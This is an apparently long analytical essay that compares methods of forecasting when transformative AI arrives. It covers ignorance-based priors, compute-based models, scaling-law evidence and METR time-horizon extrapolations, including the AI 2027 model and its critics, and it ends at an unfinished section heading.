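The central estimate of 15% for compute averages four methods, which gave 11%, 12%, 18% and 22%. The 22% came from a log-uniform prior much like Christiano's. Davidson spread 80% of the probability evenly over the 20 orders of magnitude between 10^21 FLOP, enough to run a human brain for two weeks, and 10^41 FLOP, the figure for evolution, so each order of magnitude got 4%. The other 20% went to larger requirements. He expected developers to add 3.3 orders of magnitude by 2036 if the largest training run cost $100 million by then, and 6.3 if it cost $100 billion. After he removed the part of the range that GPT-3 had already covered, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 15% at the lower spending level and 29% at the higher one.

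Davidson used the same record of failure to get 4% by counting years and 22% by spreading belief evenly over orders of magnitude of compute. Part of the gap comes from where the count starts. Counting compute from 1956 includes an enormous increase that produced no AGI, which weighs against early arrival. Starting at 10^21 FLOP leaves out nearly all of that increase. Davidson started there because he thought AGI would probably need at least as much computing power as a brain, and that developers would have to run it for a couple of weeks to get it working. If he was right, we can learn very little about the 2030s from the failures of the 1970s. His argument is sensible, but it relies on a claim about brains and machines that can't be derived from ignorance alone.

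To estimate an overall 8% chance of AGI by 2036, Davidson gives 30% of the initial weight to each kind of trial and 10% to AGI being impossible, then adjusts the weights for the failure to develop AGI by 2020. His cautious version gives no weight to compute and 50% to calendar years, and produces an estimate of 1%. His aggressive version gives 40% to compute and 10% to calendar years, mostly starts the count in 2000, and produces an estimate of 18%. The two versions also differ in other settings, including the first-trial probability. Davidson acknowledges that he set the weights by intuition.

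He defended the framework against the complaint that research isn't a series of independent trials with a constant chance of success. He argued that the trials are only a way of generating a curve, and that other reasonable curves with the same starting height and long-run behavior would change the 2036 estimate by less than a factor of two. In one test that supports this, he supposed that AGI requires several separate achievements instead of one, and kept the chance of success in the first hundred years fixed. His central estimate rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. But this defence covers only the shape of the curve, and the choice of what to count changes the estimate more.

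### What the reviewers objected to

Davidson published comments from outside academics alongside the report. The economist Robin Hanson opened his *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) by contrasting papers that set out their assumptions at the start with papers whose key assumptions are "scattered throughout". It would be unfair to accuse Davidson of concealing his assumptions, since he lists his four inputs in the summary and invites readers to enter their own in an online tool. But "scattered throughout" is a fairer description of the compute estimates, where a reader has to follow a chain from calendar years to researcher-years to compute before learning where the first-trial probability came from.

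Joe Halpern, a computer scientist, called the report the most serious attempt at the question he had seen, but said he wouldn't bet money on its conclusions. He suspected that ten clever people working together would find relevant factors the report had missed. For instance, a government might turn against AI research, or one country might attack another to stop it from getting AGI first, and either would change the chance of success from one year to the next. His main objection was to expressing so much uncertainty as a single probability. Someone might assign a 50% chance of heads both to a coin they know is fair and to a coin they know nothing about, and the number conceals the difference. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser also reviewed the report and, like Halpern, focused on its precision and its reliance on one probability distribution. None of the three argued that 8%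 was too high or too low.

A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Epoch AI's illustrated guide to the framework, objected more bluntly. He or she denied that AGI research has a clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability, and called the approach useless. Davidson can reply that he needs only a curve, and that the first trial is a convenient way to set its height. But he still has to set the height, and the four comparisons he used to do so are the weakest part of the report.

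A comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, the post announcing Davidson's work, shows how much the choice of unit can change a forecast. The commenter suggested counting the people interested in when AI will arrive. If their number grows exponentially, a randomly chosen one has a 50% chance of living within one doubling of AGI's arrival. If the total doubles every five years, the chance of AGI within ten years is 75%, compared with about 12% from a count of years. Few people would accept the 75%, but it is hard to object to it without explaining why popular interest is a worse measure of progress than years or compute, which requires knowledge about how progress happens.

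### One decade under four priors

The table compares several of these priors over the ten years from the end of 2026. As before, effective compute starts at 10^29 FLOP, and none of the forecasts uses evidence about what current AI systems can do.

| Prior | Growth of 10.7 times a year throughout | Growth of 1.4 times a year after four years |
|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform over compute from 10^29 to 10^50 FLOP | 49% | 24% |
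| Laplace's rule, one trial per order of magnitude since 1956 | 30% | 17% |
| Laplace's rule, one trial per year since 1956 | 12% | 12% |
| First-trial probability of 1 in 300, one trial per year since 1956 | 3% | 3% |

The bottom two rows are quick to check. There are 70 failed years by the end of 2026, so Laplace's rule gives 10/81. Setting the first-trial probability to 1 in 300 turns this into 10/379. The second row is rougher. On Davidson's figures a dollar bought a little under 10^6 FLOP in 1956, which makes about 23 orders of magnitude of failure so far and about 10 to come in the next decade if growth stays fast. (It leaves out improvements in algorithms before 2020, which would lengthen the record of failure and lower the 30% somewhat.)

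The highest figure in the table is nearly twenty times the lowest. The top two rows both measure effort in orders of magnitude of compute, but they differ in where the count begins and whether it has a ceiling. The third row uses a different unit from the second, and the fourth differs from the third in the assumption about how hard AGI looked in 1956. Someone who reports only the top row and calls it the result of not knowing has made all three choices in the direction that favors an early date, while reporting only the bottom row means making them all in favor of a late one.

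The log-uniform prior and Laplace's rule also behave differently as years pass without success. Under the log-uniform prior with fast growth, the chance of arrival in the next year rises from 4.9% in 2027 to 8.8% in 2036 if transformative AI has not arrived by then, because fewer possibilities remain below the ceiling. Under Laplace's rule over years, it falls from 1.4% to 1.2% over the same period, because each year without success is evidence that the problem is harder than it looked.

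### Is compute simply the better scale?

Defenders of the compute scale can answer that the choice isn't arbitrary. AI systems have improved as developers used more compute, and nobody thinks time alone improves them. This gives forecasters a reason to spread their prior over compute.

The reply is right that a prior over inputs uses relevant information that a prior over years ignores. Each year-based row in the table gives the same probability whether investment booms or collapses. If every chip factory in the world closed tomorrow, a sensible person would lower their estimate of the chance of transformative AI in the next ten years, but Laplace's rule over years cannot account for the closure.

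But a forecaster who prefers compute because progress has followed it can no longer claim neutrality. The prior now contains an empirical claim, and critics can ask for the evidence. Davidson acknowledged this, describing his compute trials as embracing the "specific hypothesis" that the growth of the largest training runs drives progress. He also stated a further assumption, that each 1% improvement in the level of AI technology is equally likely to be the one that yields AGI.

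Past progress is much better evidence for the first of these claims than for the second. If every tenfold increase in compute has brought a steady improvement in what AI systems can do, that would be good evidence that the next one will too. It wouldn't show how many more steps are needed. The log-uniform prior's 4.9% a year comes from assuming that each of the remaining 21 steps is equally likely to be the last one needed.

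A forecaster also doesn't have to choose a single scale. Suppose she thinks compute is 50% likely to be the right measure, and otherwise relies on years with a first-trial probability of 1 in 300. With fast growth, the 49% from compute and the 3% from years average to 26%. Raising her confidence in compute to 80% gives 40%, and lowering it to 20% gives 12%. This makes explicit how much the early probability depends on the strength of the evidence for compute, which people can investigate.

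### What does humility require?

Some people use uncertainty to argue for later dates. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is an imagined dialogue in which a character, Humbali, accuses Yudkowsky of arrogance for expecting AGI well before 2050. Humbali points out that Open Philanthropy's forecast, with a median of 2050, has higher entropy than Yudkowsky's, entropy being a standard measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. Humbali concludes that the more likely Yudkowsky is to be wrong, the further he should move towards the later forecast.

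Yudkowsky asks about a forecast with a median 50,000 years away, which someone might hold because humans have already gone about 50,000 years without building AGI. This forecast is far more spread out than Open Philanthropy's, but it implies something like 99% confidence that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years, and Humbali admits that he would call anyone who said so overconfident. He retreats to defending a median of thirty years, because it seems natural to him, as the most uncertain a person can realistically be. He says a later median amounts to a confident claim that AGI probably won't arrive within thirty years, and an earlier one to a confident claim that it probably will.

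Humbali is a comic figure, and Yudkowsky says that Open Philanthropy never argued this way, although he had met somebody who did. The exchange therefore doesn't undermine Cotra's model, but it does undermine any argument that goes straight from "I might be wrong" to a particular date, including arguments for early dates. It also doesn't support Yudkowsky's own expectation that transformative AI will arrive well before 2050. He declined to give a year or a probability because he thought his numbers would be worse than his intuitions.

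Humbali's appeal to mathematics fails for the same reason as the principle of indifference, because how spread out a forecast is depends on the scale. For example, a forecast with an 80% interval of 25 to 100 years is wider in years than one with an interval of six months to 50 years (75 against 49.5), but narrower in multiples, since its ends differ by a factor of 4 rather than 100. If both are lognormal, the first gives about a 0.1% chance of arrival within ten years and the second gives 65%. Someone who wants to adopt the less confident forecast therefore still has to choose whether to measure spread in years or in multiples.

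Yudkowsky advises people who don't know to treat their probabilities as a description of their own ignorance, and not to call someone else overconfident merely for having a narrower forecast. This advice encourages courtesy, but it doesn't much help a minister set a budget. Halpern's more practical suggestion is to keep several probability distributions separate, give each a weight, and choose the action with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how much better another action would have done.

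Davidson gave a small example in his response. Suppose that spending on AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not spending is worth 1 either way. AGI is near in only one of five equally weighted forecasts. Averaging them makes spending worth 0.6 and not spending worth 1, so the planner doesn't spend. Under Halpern's rule, the worst regret from spending is 1 and the worst from not spending is 2, so the planner spends. A planner can therefore prepare for early arrival without first agreeing that it is likely. The planner still has to decide which forecasts to include, and a poorly supported forecast could change the decision as easily as a well-supported one.

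## Is computing power what decides when transformative AI arrives?

A forecaster who counts orders of magnitude of compute assumes that compute is the binding input, the resource whose shortage holds back progress. Developers might instead lack a good enough learning method, the right training data, spare chips for trying out ideas, or experience of how AI systems behave in real workplaces. Critics say compute-based forecasters assume that algorithms will keep improving steadily and give very little probability to a shortage of anything other than compute.

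The charge is easiest to see as a multiplication. By the route that such a forecast describes, the chance of transformative AI within ten years is:

chance that developers can afford enough compute × chance that everything else is ready, given enough compute

Christiano's shortcut gives about 20% for the first term, and reading that as the chance of arrival assumes that the second term is 100%. Suppose that developers also need a learning method, data and real-world testing, and that each has an 80% chance of being ready in time if the others are. The second term is then 51%, and the forecast drops to 10%. At 95% each, it drops only to 17%. A critic can shrink any forecast by listing enough conditions, and a company rich enough to buy the compute can probably pay for data and testing too. Even so, leaving out the second term still treats it as 100%.

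Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes Cotra explaining that her model estimates when somebody could afford to train a transformative model with existing methods, not when transformative AI will arrive. She expected it to overstate the chance of early arrival but understate the chance of arrival by a date like 2075, because researchers would probably have found a different route by then. She treated the output as a rough central estimate, and acknowledged that this judgement combined "a large cloud of heterogeneous considerations". Using that estimate for 2036 therefore assumes that the corrections roughly cancel out, which she believed mostly on intuition.

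### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

In his 2021 dialogue, Yudkowsky goes further and denies that anyone can work out from biology how much compute is required. He imagines an argument in 1988 with Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher who had estimated from the workings of the retina that a brain performs about 10^13 operations per second. The imagined Moravec extrapolates the growth of computing power and concludes that strong AI should arrive around 2010, give or take about seven years. He was nearly right about the hardware, since supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI didn't follow.

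Yudkowsky's explanation is that the date depends on three things, and Moravec could extrapolate only one of them. AI arrives when

C(t) ≥ R(K(t))

where C is the compute available at time t, K is what researchers know about building minds, and R is the compute they need given that knowledge. Moravec had a good graph of C. He had no such graph of K, and almost nothing was known about R. Yudkowsky compares this to his own joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if that were exactly true, nobody could use it to date the end of the world without knowing the current minimum.

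He may have been unfair to Moravec. Readers who went back to the 1988 book found that Moravec expected humanlike computing power to cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030. They disagreed about whether Moravec also expected machines as intelligent as people by 2028 or only the hardware for them.

Not knowing R is no reason to expect a late date, whatever Moravec meant. Yudkowsky thought that brains compute very wastefully and that researchers who knew what they were doing could build an equally powerful mind with less computation. He expected AI sooner than Cotra did, probably by a method nobody had yet worked out. His objection therefore removes one reason for assigning a 15% chance to transformative AI arriving in the next decade, but it doesn't justify a lower figure.

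Karnofsky replied that the dialogue mostly attacks an assumption Cotra didn't make, that developers would use 2020 methods. Cotra claimed that once those methods are affordable at a sufficient scale, somebody will plausibly succeed with them or with something cheaper. A better method would bring the date forward, so the compute estimate works as a soft upper bound.

Yudkowsky had already objected that a bound requires the brute-force method to work at all. He suspected that a GPT-style model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond the level of GPT-3. Karnofsky thought that something close to existing methods probably would work. He also saw little reason to be confident of a new paradigm by 2040, because deep learning had produced most of the previous decade's breakthroughs.

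Karnofsky's reply defends the model as a bound, which gives little information about the next ten years. He conceded that the model gives people who expect AI soon on other grounds no reason to change their minds. He argued against earlier dates mainly because nobody had argued strongly for them and the burden of proof lay with those who expected them. Several people he knew had read the same report and arrived at median estimates of 15 years or less.

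### If current methods fizzle

Many people came to expect transformative AI soon because of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In an online exchange in 2025, a critic argued that if these models stopped improving, those people should go back to expecting it much later. Neuroscience is an old field, and neuroscientists still haven't found the brain's core learning algorithm, if there is one, so the critic saw no compelling reason to expect a much better method within five or ten years.

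Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defended a probability of about 20% for AGI over the next decade even if current progress fizzled. His main reason was that training at the scale of a human lifetime had become cheap. He put a lifetime of brain activity at perhaps 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which cost about $200,000 at the time and which he expected to cost about $30,000 five years later. A billion dollars buys 5,000 such runs at the first price and about 33,000 at the second. If AGI becomes possible around the time researchers can afford many experiments at this scale, that time has already come. Greenblatt added that developers would increase compute by many more orders of magnitude and invest much more in research.

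The critic asked why the relevant amount should be close to one lifetime instead of closer to the whole of evolution, which may have been inefficient but had far more data to learn from. Greenblatt gave some weight to both. The critic's wider worry was that everyone seemed to expect AGI in a decade or so even if the current wave failed. The critic called this a "cached belief", a conclusion that people keep after they have lost their reasons for it. When Greenblatt repeated that his figure was only 20%, the critic was no longer sure they disagreed.

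I would not expect cheap lifetime-scale training to justify 20% by itself.

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%, so even if all of that fell within the decade, the other 15 points of Greenblatt's 20% would have to come from elsewhere. A fizzle would weaken his remaining reasons, more compute and more investment, because investors pay for giant data centres in the hope that AI will keep improving. At 5% per order of magnitude of effective compute, reaching 20% requires four orders of magnitude in ten years. If effective compute grew only 1.4 times a year after a fizzle, it would grow by about one and a half orders of magnitude in that time, which gives 7%. Greenblatt did say that his figure depends on the nature of the fizzle.

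### Data, experiments and ideas

Ege Erdil, who expects remote work to be automated much later than most in the field do, thinks AI research needs experiments and real-world data as well as clever researchers. A hundred times as many researchers sharing the same chips can't run a hundred times as many experiments. He also points out that many important improvements in algorithms work only at large scale, so researchers need a lot of compute to discover them and a lot more to benefit from them. If the supply of chips stopped growing, he would not expect algorithms to keep improving at anything like the current rate.

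Tom Davidson accepts the point about scale but thinks it matters less than Erdil does. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), he gives an invented example. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the algorithms appear to have become 3.3 times as efficient. But when the company runs the 2026 algorithms with only 10^25 FLOP, it gets a model that the 2025 algorithms could have matched with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is a gain of 2.5 times. The difference between the two gains is progress that depended on having more chips.

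Davidson guesses that the real difference is small, because companies probably measure their algorithms every few months, before compute has grown much. He asks the companies to publish the figures that would settle the question. With his invented numbers, the yearly rate of improvement (measured in orders of magnitude) falls by about a quarter. That reduction hardly matters if AI could speed up its own development many times over, but it matters a lot if the feedback is only just strong enough to sustain itself.

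Data may be a more important shortage than computing power. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a typical training recipe and a typical public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations of them, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient, for a combined gain of about 44 times in six years. Cotra had assumed the compute required would halve every two to three years, which gives a gain of four to eight times over the same period.

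Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, about thirty thousand times less than GPT-3, and they warn that careful data selection may help big models less. They also think model research contributed mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable, for example by stopping big training runs from breaking down. Their efficiency figures don't capture this contribution. If AI-generated data is a poor substitute for new human text, the main source of these gains could run out. Patel and Han have no particular reason to expect that, but they call it a crucial question.

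Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) shows how much new ideas can reduce the compute requirement. Magic, a startup, matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, with about 50 times less compute. The run cost about half a million dollars and used around half as much compute as GPT-3, which is also around half of Greenblatt's figure for a human lifetime. This fits Yudkowsky's claim that the requirement depends on what researchers know. Compute still mattered with the better methods, because Magic got a considerably better model when it then used ten times as much.

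The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 is harder to classify. These models write out long chains of working before they answer, which they learn to do through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward successful attempts. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. They were about equally good at predicting text after their initial training, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of general capability and o3 scored 149. One critic of Cotra's model saw reasoning models as the kind of change Yudkowsky had warned about, since progress sped up even though GPT-5 used less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4. A defender replied that the change had produced roughly two years of progress with almost no extra compute but left the long-run relationship between compute and performance much as it was.

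The effect of any one new idea is hard to isolate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress sped up on three of four measures of AI capability, but developers were at the same time increasing the compute used to run models, the amount of reinforcement learning and the length of the models' reasoning. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. This gives some support to the view that reinforcement learning improves what developers train for more than it improves general ability, and that a further change of method is still to come.

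### What scaling laws predict

The best evidence for compute-based forecasting is that some of its regularities have lasted. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. According to CoRecursive, a podcast about software, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that loss falls as a power law in compute, data and the number of parameters. This means that each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by the same percentage, which is about 11% if the exponent is 0.05.

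Something similar may hold for reinforcement learning. Microsoft AI (2026) designed its training system for "sustained log-linear climbs", in which each doubling of the amount of training adds roughly the same number of points to a test score. The company reports such climbs over thousands of training steps in mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check the answer.

Kaplan (2026), now chief science officer at Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, though loss leaves out everything that reinforcement learning adds. That omission is large. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models with public parameters and found that, among models with equal loss, capability still rose about half as fast (plausible range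 35% to 75%) as it did among the best such models overall. He is unsure whether the result holds for the leading companies' private models.

A reliable loss curve also doesn't show at what level of loss AI would become transformative. When OpenAI published its loss figures in November 2026, Yudkowsky said nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

### A sevenfold speed-up

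The OpenAI figures come from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the loss of 13 models on a sample of OpenAI's own code. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, believes that progress in pretraining is the key to understanding the course of AI. Cotra, who now works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, analysed the figures with colleagues. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

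Steady growth in compute can't explain why the decline in loss became seven times steeper. Under a power law, steady growth should make loss fall by slightly less each year. For the decline to steepen that much, the effective compute used in pretraining has to grow at least seven times as fast, measured in orders of magnitude per year. The world's supply of chips did not speed up that much. Either OpenAI's methods improved abruptly or the earlier years were unusually slow.

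*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), by an online commenter, makes a good case that the earlier years were slow. It argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used its spare compute. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw doesn't insist on this account but thinks anyone proposing a more dramatic one should have to show that theirs is better. Averaged over the period since late 2022, the loss fell by a little under 0.05 a year, about twice the old rate rather than seven times.

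The figures have weaknesses. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into pieces, which affects the loss per piece. Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. The post expresses doubt about this, but notes that OpenAI admits the code sample is small.

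The same post points out that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. For almost three years this looked rather like the levelling-off that Yudkowsky predicted. Improvement resumed in 2026, which counts against his prediction, but not decisively, because he was talking about the original GPT design and OpenAI has changed its methods since.

If the speed-up is real, it makes compute-based forecasting less reliable and its early dates more likely. Suppose that raw compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, about a tripling, and that a forecaster spreads probability evenly over 21 orders of magnitude of effective compute. If better methods add nothing, the next ten years get 24% of the probability. If they add another half an order of magnitude a year, the decade gets 48%, and if they add a whole one, it gets 71%. The 2026 figures are a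 reason to move towards 71%. But the forecast then depends heavily on the pace of research, which is much harder to project than the output of chip factories, and a burst caused by two years of stored-up work wouldn't repeat every year.

A similar catch-up may explain other apparent accelerations. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger observes that the rate of improvement roughly doubled for OpenAI's models in 2024 and for Anthropic's in late 2025. He suggests that both companies may have moved to large-scale reinforcement learning, but at different times. If so, forecasters who read Anthropic's later speedup as AI accelerating its own development are mistaking the adoption of an existing method for a new trend.

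### Necessary, sufficient or merely correlated?

Progress towards transformative AI would almost certainly slow badly without more compute. For example, Christiano compared Fritz, the program that won the 1995 computer chess championship, with a modern one. Modern software could have won that championship with about 50 times less compute, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by far more than a thousandfold. But no realistic amount of hardware would make the old software play at the 2015 standard. Hardware and ideas each make the other more useful, so it makes little sense to ask how much compute transformative AI needs regardless of method.

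The case that compute is sufficient is much weaker. If gw is right, OpenAI had compute that it couldn't turn into a better pretrained model for two years, because it lacked the know-how. But its models improved greatly in that time through reinforcement learning, and a two-year delay has little effect on an early forecast. If the chance of arrival is 2% a year, such a delay lowers the chance of arrival within a decade only from 20% to 16%. A missing learning method that nobody knows how to find could lower that chance far more, and OpenAI's recovery from an engineering problem is poor evidence about how long finding one would take.

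Compute and AI progress have risen together, but the usual measure, effective compute, makes the link look tighter than it is. Effective compute rises by definition whenever someone finds better data or a better algorithm, even if the number of chips stays the same. A smooth graph of it therefore can't show that chips caused the progress, and anyone who extends the graph into the 2030s is also predicting discoveries not yet made.

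## Do time-horizon models fix an early date through the shape of the curve?

The evaluation organisation METR measures AI systems by their time horizon, which is less abstract than effective compute and closer to the work that the systems can do. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Horizons have grown quickly, and several of the best-known forecasts of an early arrival of transformative AI extrapolate this growth.

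### Measuring a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in programming and machine learning. A person can do the shortest in about a second, and the longest takes 30 hours. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks so that the researchers could time them. The researchers then gave the same tasks to AI models and fitted this formula to each model's results:

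chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. β controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's horizon, h, is the task length at which its chance of success is 50%, because the bracket is zero when t equals h.

GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Over that period, the horizon of the best models doubled about every 207 days. Horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter but grew at almost the same pace.

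To turn this record into a forecast, somebody has to choose a target horizon that would count as reaching the milestone and a curve that extends the record, then read off the date when the curve reaches the target. Kwa and colleagues chose one working month, or 167 hours, and got a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031. A rough check gives a similar answer. Going from 110 minutes to 167 hours takes six and a half doublings, which is 3.7 years at 207 days per doubling, or 2.5 years at 143 days, the pace among 2024 models.

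The target horizon is harder to justify when the milestone is AI being able to do a job. In the model behind *AI 2027*, Eli Lifland thought AI would need a horizon of ten years to replace an AI company's programmers, while his fellow forecaster Nikola Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. If the horizon doubles every seven months, AI would reach the ten-year target 3.6 years after the six-week one.

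The measurements are also open to dispute. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, although they improved on those at a similar rate. The length of a task also depends on who does it. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the people who maintained it, and a factor of 18 corresponds to more than two years of progress on the graph. By early 2026 METR was also running short of hard tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set, and the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that, as a result, nobody could tell whether an apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

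### When each doubling takes less time

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described a future in which AI research is automated in 2027. They later noted that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. The supporting model estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, roughly an AI that can do an AI company's programming 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as its human engineers. In the simpler of the model's two versions, the forecasters gave about 40% of the weight to an exponential curve, on which every doubling of the time horizon takes the same time, and about 40% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

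Both curves started in early 2025 from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, with a first doubling time of 4.5 months. On the faster curve, n doublings take

45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

The total stays below 45 months however large n gets, so the curve passes every possible horizon before about the end of 2028. After that, the formula has no sensible value.

| Target horizon | Doublings needed | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
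|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks of work | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| Ten years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| A thousand years | 22.9 | 103 months | 41 months |
| A million years | 32.9 | 148 months | 44 months |

Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed greatly about what a superhuman coder would require. That disagreement shifts the date by 28 months on the exponential curve, but by less than eight on the faster curve. Adopting the faster curve therefore largely settles the date, however difficult one thinks the job is.

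The starting horizon also matters little on the faster curve. A reader of the forecast reran the simulation with a starting horizon of an absurd 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The change delays a six-week horizon by more than 13 years on the exponential curve, but by only 15 months on the faster one. The simulation's most likely arrival date still fell in 2026, but its median moved to 2035, presumably because the exponential runs now took much longer. So the complaint that the starting horizon made no difference is right about the faster curve and the early peak it produced, but wrong about the forecast as a whole.

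### titotal's critique

Much of this analysis comes from titotal, a pseudonymous writer and computational physicist who published a detailed critique of the model in June 2025. His main complaint was that the forecasters gave almost no reason to prefer this curve to the many other accelerating curves.

They had argued, for instance, that moving from one-month to two-month tasks takes less new skill than moving from one-day to two-day tasks. Under the 10% rule, the later step takes about 60% as long as the earlier one. titotal doubted that the later step takes less new skill even for people. He thought it even less likely for language models, because they learn from examples and there are far more examples of short tasks than long ones. The forecasters also pointed out that horizons had doubled every three and a half months in 2024 and 2025, but a one-time move to a faster exponential would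 look the same over so short a period.

METR's record then had only 11 data points. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them, each with three parameters, and saw almost no difference in how well they matched the data. By 2030, one curve predicted an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

He also objected to how the model handled uncertainty. The simulation drew many of its inputs at random from wide ranges, which produced a broad spread of dates. But every run used exactly 15 minutes as the starting horizon, and every accelerating run made each doubling take exactly 10% less time than the one before. With a 5% reduction, the ten-year horizon arrives after 51 months instead of 37, and with a 15% reduction it arrives after 28. A wide forecast can therefore leave out one of the largest sources of uncertainty, and readers can't tell this from its width.

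The forecasters added a speed-up to both curves to account for AI helping with its own development, so even the "exponential" version grew faster than exponentially. titotal ran this part of the model backwards and found that it implied AI progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, although Jurkovic had written that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%.

The forecasters preferred a more complicated version of the model, which began with the date when AI would score 1.5 on RE-Bench, a test of machine learning engineering. They assumed that scores would level off at 2.0, and reported that any ceiling from 1.75 to 2.25 gave much the same answer. All of those ceilings are above 1.5, so the check could hardly have given a very different answer. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never have reached 1.5. In any case, the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen by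 judgement, not the dates from the fitted curve.

### What the forecasters conceded

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal a $500 bounty, dropped one of their arguments for acceleration, and agreed that a graph they had shared widely did not resemble a typical run of the model. Lifland also accepted that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary and that the model's many adjustable inputs were a reason to distrust its forecast.

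He disagreed that rejecting the curve also refuted the conclusion. He argued that nobody has data on some of the things that matter most, and that leaving them out is also a choice. He still thought acceleration was likely at long horizons, since going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks seems easier than going from one-day to ten-day tasks. He said that someone who ruled out any built-in acceleration but accepted the rest of the model should still give a superhuman coder more than a 10% chance by the end of 2027.

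That last figure is his best defence, because it shows that the early date did not come only from the shape of the curve. But the revised model gave a probability between 25% and 40% by the same date, so a good part of the early probability may well have depended on the shape. His argument about centuries also applies better to a ten-year target than to a six-week one, because AI would reach the six-week target long before the point where he thought the case for acceleration was strong.

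When METR tested GPT-5 in August 2025, an online commenter, tdko, noted that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, while the *AI 2027* graph showed four hours by the end of the year. The forecasters had already disowned that graph, so the miss counts for less against their forecasting model. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put little probability on AI completing month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028, which would have required the horizon to double about every three and a half months from 25 minutes. The post described full automation of AI research in the remaining time as unlikely even if AI reached that level.

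Epoch AI later tried the kind of test that titotal had found missing, fitting several curves to part of the data and comparing how well each predicted the rest. Time horizons were one of the three measures that had accelerated. This supports Lifland's view that a plain exponential was too slow, but a curve can accelerate for a while without reaching infinity in 2028.

Lifland soon allowed the rate of shortening to vary between runs. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the whole model with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding three to five years later. The group attributed much of the later date to lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. Titotal had also criticized that part of the old model.

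By August 2026 the forecasters were looking for something better than time horizons. Lifland and colleagues wrote that the method had "huge weaknesses". It was unclear which horizon would amount to automated coding, or whether any finite horizon would. They now favoured coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, and assumed that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was then 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that full automation corresponded to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings and gives a date of May 2028.

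This curve has no built-in date by which it must reach infinity, so the forecast depends heavily on its starting value. Starting from the average uplift of about 4 that Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026 brings the date forward to September 2027. Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04, from a METR experiment that METR itself thought was biased downwards, pushes it back to spring 2030. Researchers can measure uplift, but they don't yet agree on the measurement.

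### METR's report on Anthropic

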